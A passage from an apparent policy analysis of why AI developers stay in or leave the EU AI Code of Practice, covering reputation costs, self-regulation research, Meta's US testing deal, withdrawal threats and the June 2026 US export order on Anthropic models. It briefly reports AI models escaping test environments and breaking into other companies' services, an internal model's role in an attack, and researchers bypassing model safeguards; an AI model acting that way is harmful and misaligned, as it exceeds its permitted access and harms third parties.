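For example, in May 2021 the Belgian authority approved the EU Cloud Code of Conduct, which Google, Microsoft, IBM, SAP and Alibaba Cloud joined. The following month, the French authority approved a code by CISPE, an association of cloud infrastructure providers. Amazon and the French company OVHcloud used that code. Alibaba has not signed the AI Code, but its cloud business accepted a European code that helps it to sell.

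The EU Cloud Code covers individual services, so a company can enter one product and leave out another. Its monitoring body, SCOPE Europe, checks each service and lists it in a public register with a compliance level from one to three. At level one, the provider mostly supplies its own evidence, while at level three, independent audits or certificates support all of it. Customers can look up the service they want to buy, which is more useful than a list of companies.

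Neither code is publicly known to have suspended or excluded a large provider. The members may have complied, but the lack of expulsions is weak evidence that they did. Their fees pay for the monitoring, so a monitoring body that expelled Microsoft or Amazon would lose a large customer.

Uptake has been modest. A few dozen companies at most adhere to either code, in a market with thousands of providers, and European authorities have approved only a handful of cross-border codes since the GDPR took effect in 2018. Approval is slow. National authorities reviewed a forerunner of the EU Cloud Code in 2015, six years before the final version passed. Members must also pay for monitoring, yet membership counts as only one "element" of proof. Many customers already accept certificates under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for information security, which companies can use worldwide.

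The AI Code gives customers less reason to care whether a developer has signed than the GDPR codes do. The AI Act has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 28(5), so a business gains no formal legal credit for choosing a signatory's model. The Code also has no independent body that can suspend a signatory, and the Commission doesn't explain why a company is no longer on its list of signatories. If the Commission wanted to raise R, it could explain removals and tell businesses how a signatory's documents help them meet their own duties under the Act.

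### Whether membership says anything about a company

Customers would be right to ignore a signature if good and bad companies were equally likely to sign. The best-known study of this problem, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* by King and Lenox (2000), examined Responsible Care. The American chemical industry launched this programme of safety and environmental principles in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people.

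King and Lenox followed about 3,600 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic releases that companies must report to the US government. They compared each plant's releases, weighted by toxicity, with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members, even though dirty plants usually have more cheap improvements available.

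At the time, Responsible Care did not require outside audits and had no explicit penalties for members that ignored its principles. King and Lenox concluded that a programme like this attracts companies that want the reputation without the work. Because companies chose whether to join, their comparison can't show what members would have done outside the programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this choice statistically and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% on average.

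The same two researchers found the opposite for accidents. *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) estimates that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by roughly two thirds. An explosion stops production and makes the news, so a company has its own reasons to prevent one, whereas slow pollution mostly harms other people. The accident result is arguably the closer comparison for the Safety and Security chapter. It would suggest that signatories work harder on failures that would embarrass them, such as a model that hacks another company, than on harms nobody could trace to their models.

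ISO 14001, the international standard for environmental management, has a better record. A certified plant must pass regular outside audits and can lose its certificate, although the standard covers how the plant manages pollution and doesn't limit the amount. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations, after adjusting for the kinds of plants that sought it. The paper attributed this to the standard's good reputation, which made extra environmental work worth paying for.

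In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions* (2005), King, Lenox and Terlaak studied nearly 8,000 American manufacturing plants and found that they were more likely to seek an ISO 14001 certificate when their buyers were far away or had other reasons to distrust them. A certificate therefore seems to be worth most to companies whose customers can't check for themselves. Nearly every customer of a frontier developer is in that position, but those customers have also heard of OpenAI and Google, and a famous company needs a certificate less than an unknown supplier does.

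The AI Code resembles Responsible Care in some ways and ISO 14001 in others. It requires outside evaluation of the riskiest models and has a public authority behind it, but nobody audits every signatory each year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests that signing the Code is so far a poor guide to a company's safety. Meta, which has signed nothing, rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which signed the Safety and Security chapter, fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade. Mistral signed the whole Code and came last. The index covers only a few companies and reflects its reviewers' judgement, so it can't show that signing makes no difference, but it gives customers a reason not to rely on the list of signatories alone.

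Membership can also protect a whole industry's reputation. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company hurt the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the industry created Responsible Care. Investors apparently gave the programme some credit despite its members' record on pollution. If the AI Code works the same way, part of the cost of a large developer's exit would fall on the companies that stay, and the departing developer would not count it in its own R.

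### Meta and the American model reviews

Meta's holdout in the United States shows what a government can achieve by singling out one company. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests models for national security risks under voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic were already working with the government when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to testing before release. An executive order of 2 June then invited developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners received them.

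Three weeks later, Meta was the only major American developer without an agreement, and officials were pressing it by email, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The emails were confidential and are known only through four people who spoke to *The New York Times*. Meta told Reuters that it was working through the details and hoped "to sign the agreement soon". Herald Business reported that the Commerce Department called such agreements standard practice. The government had also just blocked foreign access to Anthropic models, which gave Meta reason to take the emails seriously.

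The pressure didn't visibly delay Meta's next product. The company released Muse Spark 1.1 on 9 July, just over two weeks after the story broke, and claimed it surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (Weiss, 2026, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*). None of the published accounts establishes whether the government tested the model first.

On 4 August Meta joined its rivals at the White House and agreed to a voluntary review framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework apparently excludes models whose weights anyone can download, which Meta has often released. So Meta gave way six weeks after the press reported that it was holding out, but the arrangement it accepted is light. It isn't publicly clear whether Meta also signed a testing agreement with CAISI. The framework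 was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Customers and investors therefore can't check whether Meta keeps to it, and only the government could punish Meta for leaving.

By then Meta was helping to shape what came next. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly phoned President Trump about a proposed AI regulator, and industry would run both versions under consideration, according to *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that Meta also signed the White House pledge of 29 September, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Zuckerberg told reporters that the pledge would involve internal risk reviews and outside auditors, according to *Trump,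 top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

Meta has refused to sign the EU Code since July 2025, when MLex's *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice* (2025) reported its decision. The contrast has several possible explanations. The American request came from Meta's home government, required little of Meta, and had already been accepted by all its main rivals. In Europe, the large Chinese developers had not signed either, and refusing may have earned Meta some goodwill in Washington. Two cases can't separate these explanations, but they suggest that R depends heavily on who is asking and how many competitors have already agreed.

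Nolan reports that Meta also disclosed a safety incident in August, in which Muse Spark 1.1 gained unintended internet access during a cybersecurity test and broke into another company's service. The testing firm, Irregular, had set up the test environment wrongly. It compared the case to one that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Such incidents therefore can't fully explain why the AI Office's reported enquiries concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed the Code, and not Meta. The Office may have written to Meta without saying so, or it may have considered the other cases more serious.

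### The statement against Anthropic

The harshest public attack on a developer's safety reputation in 2026 targeted Anthropic, which had signed the whole Code. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also says the company has "quietly weakened its safety pledges", including by dropping a commitment to pause, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

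The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the statement as a challenge to Anthropic's safety branding shortly before the company went public. The signatories had very different views of AI. Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’* names both Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. Another signatory, Igor Babuschkin, co-founded the rival developer xAI. About 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to Frank (2026) in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. Protesters also left messages outside Anthropic's headquarters, according to Combs (2026) in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*.

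Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the statement. 凤凰网's *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026) reports that the company set its share price at $83 on the day of the statement, above its first range of $70 to $78, and that orders came to almost seven times the number of shares on offer. Anthropic sold 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million, raising $81.3 billion.

The sale is weak evidence of the statement's effect, because investors had placed most of their orders before they could read it. The shares had also never traded, so there was no earlier market price to compare with. The sale is better evidence of how investors responded to the underlying criticism. They had known for months that Anthropic had weakened its pledges and that its models had broken into other organisations' systems, and they still paid more than the company first asked.

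There is no obvious damage to sales either. Anthropic took in almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier, and by the end of September over 11,900 customers were each paying it more than $100,000 a year. But growth this fast could hide a loss. If safety concerns had driven away 3% of potential revenue that quarter, the loss would have been about $500 million, and nobody outside the company could have detected it. These figures also predate the statement, and no published data yet show whether it has affected sales or hiring.

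The statement singles out Anthropic because the company "uniquely portrays itself as an AI safety company". Meta makes no such claim, so it has less to lose from this kind of criticism. A developer that markets itself as safety-focused therefore probably has a higher R than one that doesn't, even if both do the same work. Unfortunately, this also means a company can reduce its exposure to such criticism by promising less from the start.

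### Putting a range on R

For customers, the yearly loss is

sales × share of sales lost because of the exit × profit margin.

Customers that were leaving anyway don't count as losses from the exit. An official can also include the cost of replacing staff who resign over the exit and any increase in insurance premiums. Relations with governments outside the EU can increase or reduce R.

For the earlier developer with a turnover of €20 billion, we assume that a fifth of its sales are in the EU, that a tenth of those EU sales are to public bodies, and that its profit margin is 40%. All the percentages in the table are guesses, as is the €1 million cost of replacing one researcher.

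| Part of R | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private customers in the EU, sales of €3.6 billion | No loss | 0.1% lost, €1.4 million | 1% lost, €14.4 million |
| Public buyers in the EU, sales of €0.4 billion | No loss | 1% lost, €1.6 million | 10% lost, €16 million |
| Staff who resign over the exit | None | 2 people, €2 million | 20 people, €20 million |
| Insurance, premiums of €20 million | No change | No change | 10% more, €2 million |
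| Governments outside the EU | Gain of €10 million | No effect | Loss of €10 million |
| R per year | −€10 million | €5.0 million | €62.4 million |

The table leaves out investors to avoid counting the same loss twice. A share price falls mainly because investors expect lower profits, and the other rows already include those.

The share price is far too noisy to serve as a check on the total. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, lost $70 million a year for ten years by leaving the Code. The total loss would be $700 million, or about 0.05% of its value. Shares in technology companies often move by 2% in a day for no clear reason, which for this company would be $30 billion. A flat share price after an exit would therefore rule out only a very large loss.

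The range is wide enough to change the developer's decision. In the earlier example, leaving saved €10 million a year, and the itemised estimate for proving compliance another way was €3.5 million. If the extra expected penalty outside the Code is €3 million, the developer stays as long as R is above €3.5 million. If the extra penalty is €0.6 million, R must exceed €5.9 million. At the middle estimate of €5 million for R, the developer stays in the first case but leaves in the second.

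The uncertainty matters much less for the delayed release that cost €200 million in the earlier example. Even the high estimate of R is less than a third of that, so reputation, like fines, would probably not keep the developer in the Code.

An official should adjust the range to the company. The figure in the staff row should be nearer the high end for a developer that advertises its safety record. The last row may well be negative for a developer whose home government dislikes the Code. The official should also revisit the estimate if other large developers leave, because customers can't punish an exit by switching to a signatory if the best models all come from companies outside the Code.

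Data could replace some of these guesses. The EU publishes its larger public tenders in an online database, so an official could count how many AI tenders mention the Code and how many points they give for it. Insurers could tell the AI Office in confidence whether they ask about the Code. If public buyers never consider the Code, their row would drop to zero and the middle estimate of R would fall to €3.4 million. In this example, the developer would then gain slightly by leaving, even with the higher expected penalty.

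## Testing a threat to withdraw from the market

A developer that dislikes the rules can threaten to withdraw its models from Europe. It would lose all its European sales, whereas refusing the Code means some extra paperwork and perhaps a few lost customers. The threat still puts pressure on officials, because European businesses would lose access to the models. An official who receives such a threat has to estimate whether the company would gain by carrying it out.

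### When withdrawal pays

The rule for leaving the Code can be adapted to leaving the market. A company gains from withdrawal when

K + W > P + G

K is the yearly cost of complying with the rules in that market, and W is the cost of any changes the company would then have to make worldwide. P is the profit the company earns in the market before those costs. G is the further profit it would lose because its absence would leave room for rivals.

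P is the company's sales in Europe minus the cost of serving customers there. It excludes the cost of training the model, because the company pays that whether or not it sells in Europe. A developer that reports an overall loss may therefore have a large P. W includes only changes the company would drop if it left. If another large market requires the same safety test, leaving Europe doesn't save the cost of the test.

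Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion and keeps 40% of it as profit. A large market about the size of the EU accounts for 20% of its turnover, and a small market accounts for 0.5%. All the figures in this example are invented.

| Millions of euros a year | Large market | Small market, change made worldwide | Small market, change made only there |
|---|---|---|---|
| K, local compliance | 50 | 20 | 20 |
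| W, worldwide changes | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Total cost of the rules | 350 | 320 | 20 |
| P, profit in the market | 1,600 | 40 | 40 |
| G, loss to rivals | 400 | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of leaving | 2,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Better choice | Stay | Leave | Stay |

In the large market, the rules would have to cost almost six times as much before the developer gained by leaving. In the small market, whether it gains by leaving depends on whether it can confine the change to that country. It can easily hide a button from users in one country, but training a separate model for them would be very expensive. Safety rules often concern the model itself, so W can be high. A small country that adopts strict rules alone should therefore take a threat more seriously than the EU needs to.

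Leaving a market costs more when sales there are growing. *'This is the least crazy AI is ever going to be'* (Birchall, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose more than ninefold in a year. If the developer in the example only doubled its sales in the large market each year, a two-year absence would cost it €4.8 billion in profit before counting G.

A developer can also threaten to withhold a single product, which is much more credible than threatening to leave the market. Suppose a new voice assistant would earn the developer €30 million a year in the EU, but adapting it to data protection law would cost €50 million. The developer would withhold the assistant and keep selling everything else. An official should ask which products the developer would withhold and apply the test to those.

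The test can underestimate a developer's willingness to leave if other governments are watching. If ten more countries would copy a rule that costs €20 million a year in each, accepting it in the small market could eventually cost the developer another €200 million a year. It might then leave, giving up €50 million there, to discourage the others from copying the rule.

### What developers have withheld so far

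*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, counts how often developers hold models back. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared the EU and UK releases with the American ones and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

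The researchers found that 11% of the 375 releases came late or not at all in the EU, and 7% in the UK. Those percentages come to about 41 and 26 releases, so the total of 68 cases apparently counts the EU and the UK separately. They tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. In nine others, the main reason was something else, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support.

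The main regulatory obstacle was data protection law, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than those that handle only text. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. The EU and the UK have broadly similar data protection laws. GovAI thinks the EU had more delays because its authorities enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models.

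Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK, the highest rates of the four companies. It is the only one that has refused the Code. But Meta was delaying and withholding releases before the Code existed, so the refusal can't explain most of its record.

Europe seldom had to wait for the best model available. The UK never waited for the model that ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European companies could still build on that model from the start, because Anthropic opened its API in the EU and the US at the same time. Delays became rarer over the years, and in the first five months of 2026 no publicly released model reached the EU or the UK late.

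The figures have several weaknesses as a guide to future threats. The reasons come from public sources based largely on what the companies said, and a company may prefer to blame a regulator than admit that its product wasn't ready. Many European policymakers suspected that the companies slowed their launches to make a political point, according to an article by the think tank CEPA. The count also gives a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model, and it can't include products abandoned before they were announced.

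The finding on the AI Act is the least secure, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not yet enforce them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later. One of them, John Lidiard, says in Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. That is reasonable advice, but the study gives little support to a developer that says the Code will drive it out of Europe. None of the four companies left the market in eight years, and the delays that regulation caused mostly involved personal data.

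### Earlier threats and their outcomes

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known threat by an AI developer. In London on 24 May 2023, he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. He had mainly worried that the Act would class models such as GPT-4 as high-risk. The final text gave general-purpose models their own, lighter set of duties, so OpenAI got part of what it wanted. Many other companies and some governments had asked for the same thing, so it is hard to say how much the threat contributed.

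| Case | What the company did | What happened next | Who gave way | After how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI in the EU, May 2023 | Said it might leave | Said it had no plans to leave | OpenAI | 2 days |
| Meta in the EU, July 2024 | Withheld its multimodal Llama models | Excluded EU companies from the Llama 4 licence too, in April 2025 | Neither by then | 9 months without a settlement |
| Google in Spain, December 2014 | Closed Google News | Reopened it in June 2022, after Spain changed the law | Spain | 7½ years |
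| Meta in Australia, February 2021 | Blocked news on Facebook | Restored it after the government softened its bill | Both, but mainly the government | 8 days |
| Meta in Canada, August 2023 | Blocked news on Facebook and Instagram | Kept the block in place | Neither | More than 2 years without a settlement |

The three news disputes began with laws that made platforms pay publishers. Spain's law didn't allow publishers to waive the payment. Google News carried no advertising there, so its P in the test was close to zero, and Google kept its profitable search engine running in Spain while Google News was closed. When Spain adopted new rules in 2021 that let publishers negotiate for themselves, Google agreed to bring Google News back.

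The Australian government made concessions within a week of Meta's block on news. Before applying the law to a platform, ministers would have to consider the deals it had already made with publishers and give it a month's notice. Meta signed some deals, but in March 2024 it announced that it would not renew them. Meta's victory was incomplete, because the law did produce payments to publishers for a few years.

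Google's conduct in the same Australian dispute shows why rivals matter. In January 2021 it threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Microsoft then publicly backed the law and offered to expand its search engine, Bing, to fill the gap. Google stayed and made deals with publishers. Both P and G were high because Google's search engine earned a lot of money in Australia and a competitor was visibly ready to take its users.

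Canada allows a closer comparison, because Meta and Google faced the same law there. Meta blocked news and kept the block in place during the wildfires of August 2023, even though the government asked it to lift it. Google had also threatened to remove news links, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year for an exemption. People expect a search engine to find news, whereas Meta said that news was a very small part of what its users saw. Other countries were considering similar laws, which probably gave Meta another reason to hold out.

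The withheld Llama models fit this pattern. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment" for withholding them, but it kept selling advertising in Europe and offered its smart glasses there without the AI features. Apple also held back its Apple Intelligence features, citing the EU's competition rules for large platforms, and then began to release them. CEPA concluded that most companies would find the European market too lucrative to ignore. Meta's plan to launch its Muse agent in the EU in late 2026 supports that conclusion.

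None of these companies abandoned a large market. They carried out threats when they could give up one product that earned little and keep selling the rest. A frontier developer's main product is its model, so withdrawing all its models from the EU would be more expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic than for Meta, which would still have its advertising revenue.

This record probably understates how well threats work. If a company threatens in a private meeting to leave the market and the official quietly drops the proposal, nobody outside learns of it. The threats that companies make publicly may be the ones that already failed in private.

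### The sudden loss of access in June 2026

In June 2026 Europe lost access to two frontier models overnight because of a US government order, not a European rule. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave a small number of partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21pm Washington time on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees.

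The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic tested less capable models and said they could find the same vulnerabilities.

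| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The US order arrives and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The government lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that the EU's cybersecurity agency has Mythos 5 |

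The controls lasted 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. During that time, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help with testing. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, lifted the controls on the condition that Anthropic make further commitments, including reporting malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

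#### What European users lost

Nobody has published a measurement of the damage to European businesses. Marc Warner, head of the British AI company Faculty, told Birchall that almost nobody had taken the possibility of an American cut-off seriously, and that no replacement was ready. Anthropic reportedly has more than 300,000 business customers worldwide. Rennolds reports in *'Wake-up call'* that the British MP Al Carns said researchers, companies and hospitals in Britain had lost a model they were studying, testing or piloting.

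The disruption was probably smaller than these reactions imply. Few companies can have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days, and all of Anthropic's other models kept working. But a developer that left the EU would also withdraw its older models, including those that companies had built into their products over several years.

#### What European authorities lost

The cut did more lasting harm to the EU's cyber defences. At the start of June, Anthropic was about to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA's access was confirmed only in September, more than two months after the controls ended. By contrast, ENISA received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing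 Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

The American order can explain at most 18 days of that wait. The rest may have come from negotiations over terms, Washington's continuing influence over who could use Mythos 5, or reluctance at Anthropic. The Commission has not explained the delay. Members of the European Parliament had been pressing for access since May, and in August the Commission gained the power to demand access for its own evaluations, but it hasn't said whether either made a difference. By September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get, according to Techzine.

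The Commission had little to bargain with during the cutoff. Its spokesman said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that it was studying the consequences for European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Commissioner Virkkunen replied to Washington that Europe was an economic opportunity, not a security risk (News.at, 2026, *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle*). No public account attributes the reversal to European protests.

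#### What rivals gained

The episode also gives some idea of G. Fortune (2026) reported that politicians across Europe called for support for Mistral, which was reportedly already in talks to raise $3.5 billion. UpCloud, a Finnish cloud company, told Birchall that customers now saw dependence on American suppliers as a business risk.

Customers who talk about switching may not do so, though. Birchall cites a survey by the cloud company CUDO Compute in which 43% of British organisations said that cost and performance still outweighed their concerns about sovereignty. Anthropic grew rapidly in the third quarter, which began on the day Fable 5 returned, with no visible damage from an absence of less than three weeks. A developer that stayed away for a year would give its rivals far more time to win its customers.

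#### Why an order is different from a bluff

Anthropic did not choose to leave, so we cannot infer from its absence whether it thought Europe was worth the trouble. If anything, it was keen to stay on the market. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted the Trump administration's requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

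A company that carries out a threat to leave over a European rule loses money every day it stays away, and it can return whenever it likes. Those losses make a bluff hard to sustain. Under an export order, the company also loses money, but only the government that issued the order can lift it, and that government doesn't bear the company's losses directly. Even if European officials had suspended the whole AI Act on 13 June, they would not have got Fable 5 back.

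Orders of this kind may matter more to Europe from now on than company withdrawals. On 26 June OpenAI made a limited release of a new model in the United States only, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026). GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the June order as a step towards making such cut-offs normal.

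The two kinds of loss could also combine if a developer asked its government to restrict exports in support of its complaint about European rules. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but an official assessing a threat should find out whether the company's government would also benefit from a withdrawal.

### What the AI Act still reaches after withdrawal

A developer that stops selling in the EU has no further duties under the Act for models it no longer offers there, though the Commission can still fine it for earlier breaches. What else the Act covers depends on who still uses the developer's models and where.

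#### Models inside other companies' products

Suppose Norvane, the fictional developer, closes its European sales office, and a German software company keeps selling a legal assistant that uses Norvane's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, Norvane remains the model's provider unless it has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. If it has, the German company counts as the provider, as the law firm BCLP explains.

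The German company would then have to meet the duties in Article 53 and, if the model poses systemic risk, those in Article 55. It could hardly do so without Norvane's help, so in practice it would have to find another model. A clear exclusion by the developer therefore forces its European business customers to stop using its model, but if the exclusion is vague, the developer remains subject to the Act. An official should ask a departing developer to state in its contracts exactly which models and uses it has excluded.

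#### Models used only in-house

The most capable models are often unreleased. Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, uses the term "internal deployment" for making a model available only within the company that developed it. Models deployed this way can still do harm. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's own finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the attack on Hugging Face, and argues that companies can't assume such models are outside the Act.

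The legal argument rests on the Act's coverage of AI systems that a company puts into service in the EU, including for its own use. Under recital 97, when a company builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as having been placed on the market. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. Article 2 separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development.

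Three cases show how far this might extend.

- Norvane still sells one model in the EU and uses a stronger one in-house to write that model's code and training data. The Commission could argue that the stronger model is essential to a product on the EU market.
- Norvane sells nothing in the EU, but 200 researchers in its Paris office use the stronger model every day. The model is in use in the EU, so Norvane would have to rely on the exceptions for research or internal processes.
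- Norvane has neither customers nor staff in the EU and runs the model only in California. The Act has almost nothing to attach to, even if the model later attacks a European company.

The Commission considers that a model's life begins with its main training run, a view that Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) also describes. In the first case, this view allows the Commission to look back at the early life of a model that comes within the Act. It doesn't help the Commission in the third case, because it doesn't bring a model with no connection to the EU within the Act. No court has ruled on any of these cases.

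If a developer withdrew completely, the Commission would therefore lose most of its say over the developer's strongest models, while Europeans would remain exposed to an attack by one of them. If the developer kept selling even one older model in the EU, the Commission would have a much better claim to ask about the newer ones.

#### Models with open weights

Releasing a model's weights for free doesn't by itself exempt it from the Act. According to Arnold & Porter, a provider is exempt from some of the duties if its licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, it publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, and it earns no money from the model. But providers of models that pose systemic risk must meet all the duties whatever the licence, as CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes.

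A developer can write a licence that excludes companies based in the EU, as Meta did for its multimodal Llama models. People in the EU can still get the model files, but a European company that sold a product based on them would risk breaching the licence and becoming the model's provider. The exclusion keeps law-abiding businesses away from the model but does little to stop anyone who wants to misuse it.

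### How an official can respond

An official can apply the test with fairly little information. The company's accounts may show its European sales, and its contracts with large customers contain notice periods. A developer that is hiring in Dublin and signing three-year contracts in Frankfurt probably doesn't intend to leave. The company should be able to name the provision that would make it leave and estimate K and W. If it can't, the threat is probably a negotiating position.

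When leaving would cost a company several times as much as complying, the official should keep to the timetable and ask the company to put its objection in writing. The objection may still be right, since a measure can be badly designed even if the company would never leave over it, and the official can then improve the measure. Altman's retraction after two days suggests that it also helps to make it easy for a chief executive to withdraw a threat.

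An authority should respond more quickly to a threat to withhold one product, because companies do carry out such threats. Often the company doesn't know how the law applies, and the authority can tell it. GovAI's explanation for the difference between the EU and the UK suggests that earlier guidance would have prevented some delays, but not all, because the EU also enforced the law more strictly. A delay of a month or two may be worth accepting for a product that respects people's data, as Věra Jourová, then an EU commissioner, said when CEPA asked about late launches.

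If the figures suggest that a developer would gain by leaving, the official has to compare the value of the rule with the damage the developer's departure would do. Suppose the rule prevents harm worth €300 million a year, and losing the developer's models would cost European businesses €3 billion a year. If the developer stayed away for a year, dropping the rule would be the better choice once the chance of departure exceeded 10%. If it returned after 19 days, the loss would be about €156 million, which is less than the harm the rule prevents in a year, so the rule would be worth keeping even if the developer were certain to leave.

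This calculation shows why officials sometimes give in to threats they think are unlikely to be carried out. It also suggests that having a second supplier ready would be better than giving in. If that reduced European businesses' loss to €1 billion a year, a concession would be worth making only if the chance of departure exceeded 30%. The official should also consider how safe the replacement is. CEPS notes that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found DeepSeek's R1, an open model from China, highly susceptible to attempts to bypass its safeguards. If customers moved to models like that, enforcing the rule could leave Europe less safe.

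Any concession should be public and apply to every developer. The AI Office can accept a different way of meeting a duty, and the Commission can revise its guidance or propose an amendment to the Act, but neither can exempt one company from the law to keep it in the market. A private promise not to enforce the law would be unlawful and reward the threat.

If the developer leaves anyway, the official's job is to limit the damage. Customers need notice and time to move their data. The AI Office needs the latest safety reports on models that remain in use, and a contact at the company in case one causes an incident. The official should also tell the developer what it would have to do to return, since Google stayed out of Spain until a change in the law made it worth returning.

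A cut-off ordered by a foreign government calls for diplomacy, because the company has nothing to concede. According to The Decoder, European experts disagreed in June about the longer-term answer. Some wanted large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe couldn't catch up and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. A contract can't override an export order, but it can require the developer to keep older models running and help customers switch suppliers. Public bodies could ask for such terms now, before they depend on a model that a foreign government can cut off.

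## Judging whether other developers will follow

When one developer leaves the Code, the others have to reconsider whether to stay. The exit changes two terms in the rule for when leaving is worthwhile. C, the cost saved by leaving, rises because a signatory that delays a release to finish its tests may now lose customers to a rival that doesn't. R, the reputation and business lost by leaving, may also rise because customers who insist on a signatory have fewer to choose from. Each remaining signatory then gets more of their business and has more to lose by leaving.

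The table uses invented figures to illustrate both effects for five developers of equal size. Customers who insist on a signatory bring in €12 million of profit a year, which the signatories share equally. Each rival outside the Code costs every signatory €2.5 million a year in lost sales. All other costs and benefits of leaving cancel out.

| Signatories left | Gain from being trusted, each | Loss to rivals outside, each | Net value of staying |
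|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | €2.4 million | None | +€2.4 million |
| 4 | €3.0 million | €2.5 million | +€0.5 million |
| 3 | €4.0 million | €5.0 million | −€1.0 million |
| 2 | €6.0 million | €7.5 million | −€1.5 million |
| 1 | €12.0 million | €10.0 million | +€2.0 million |

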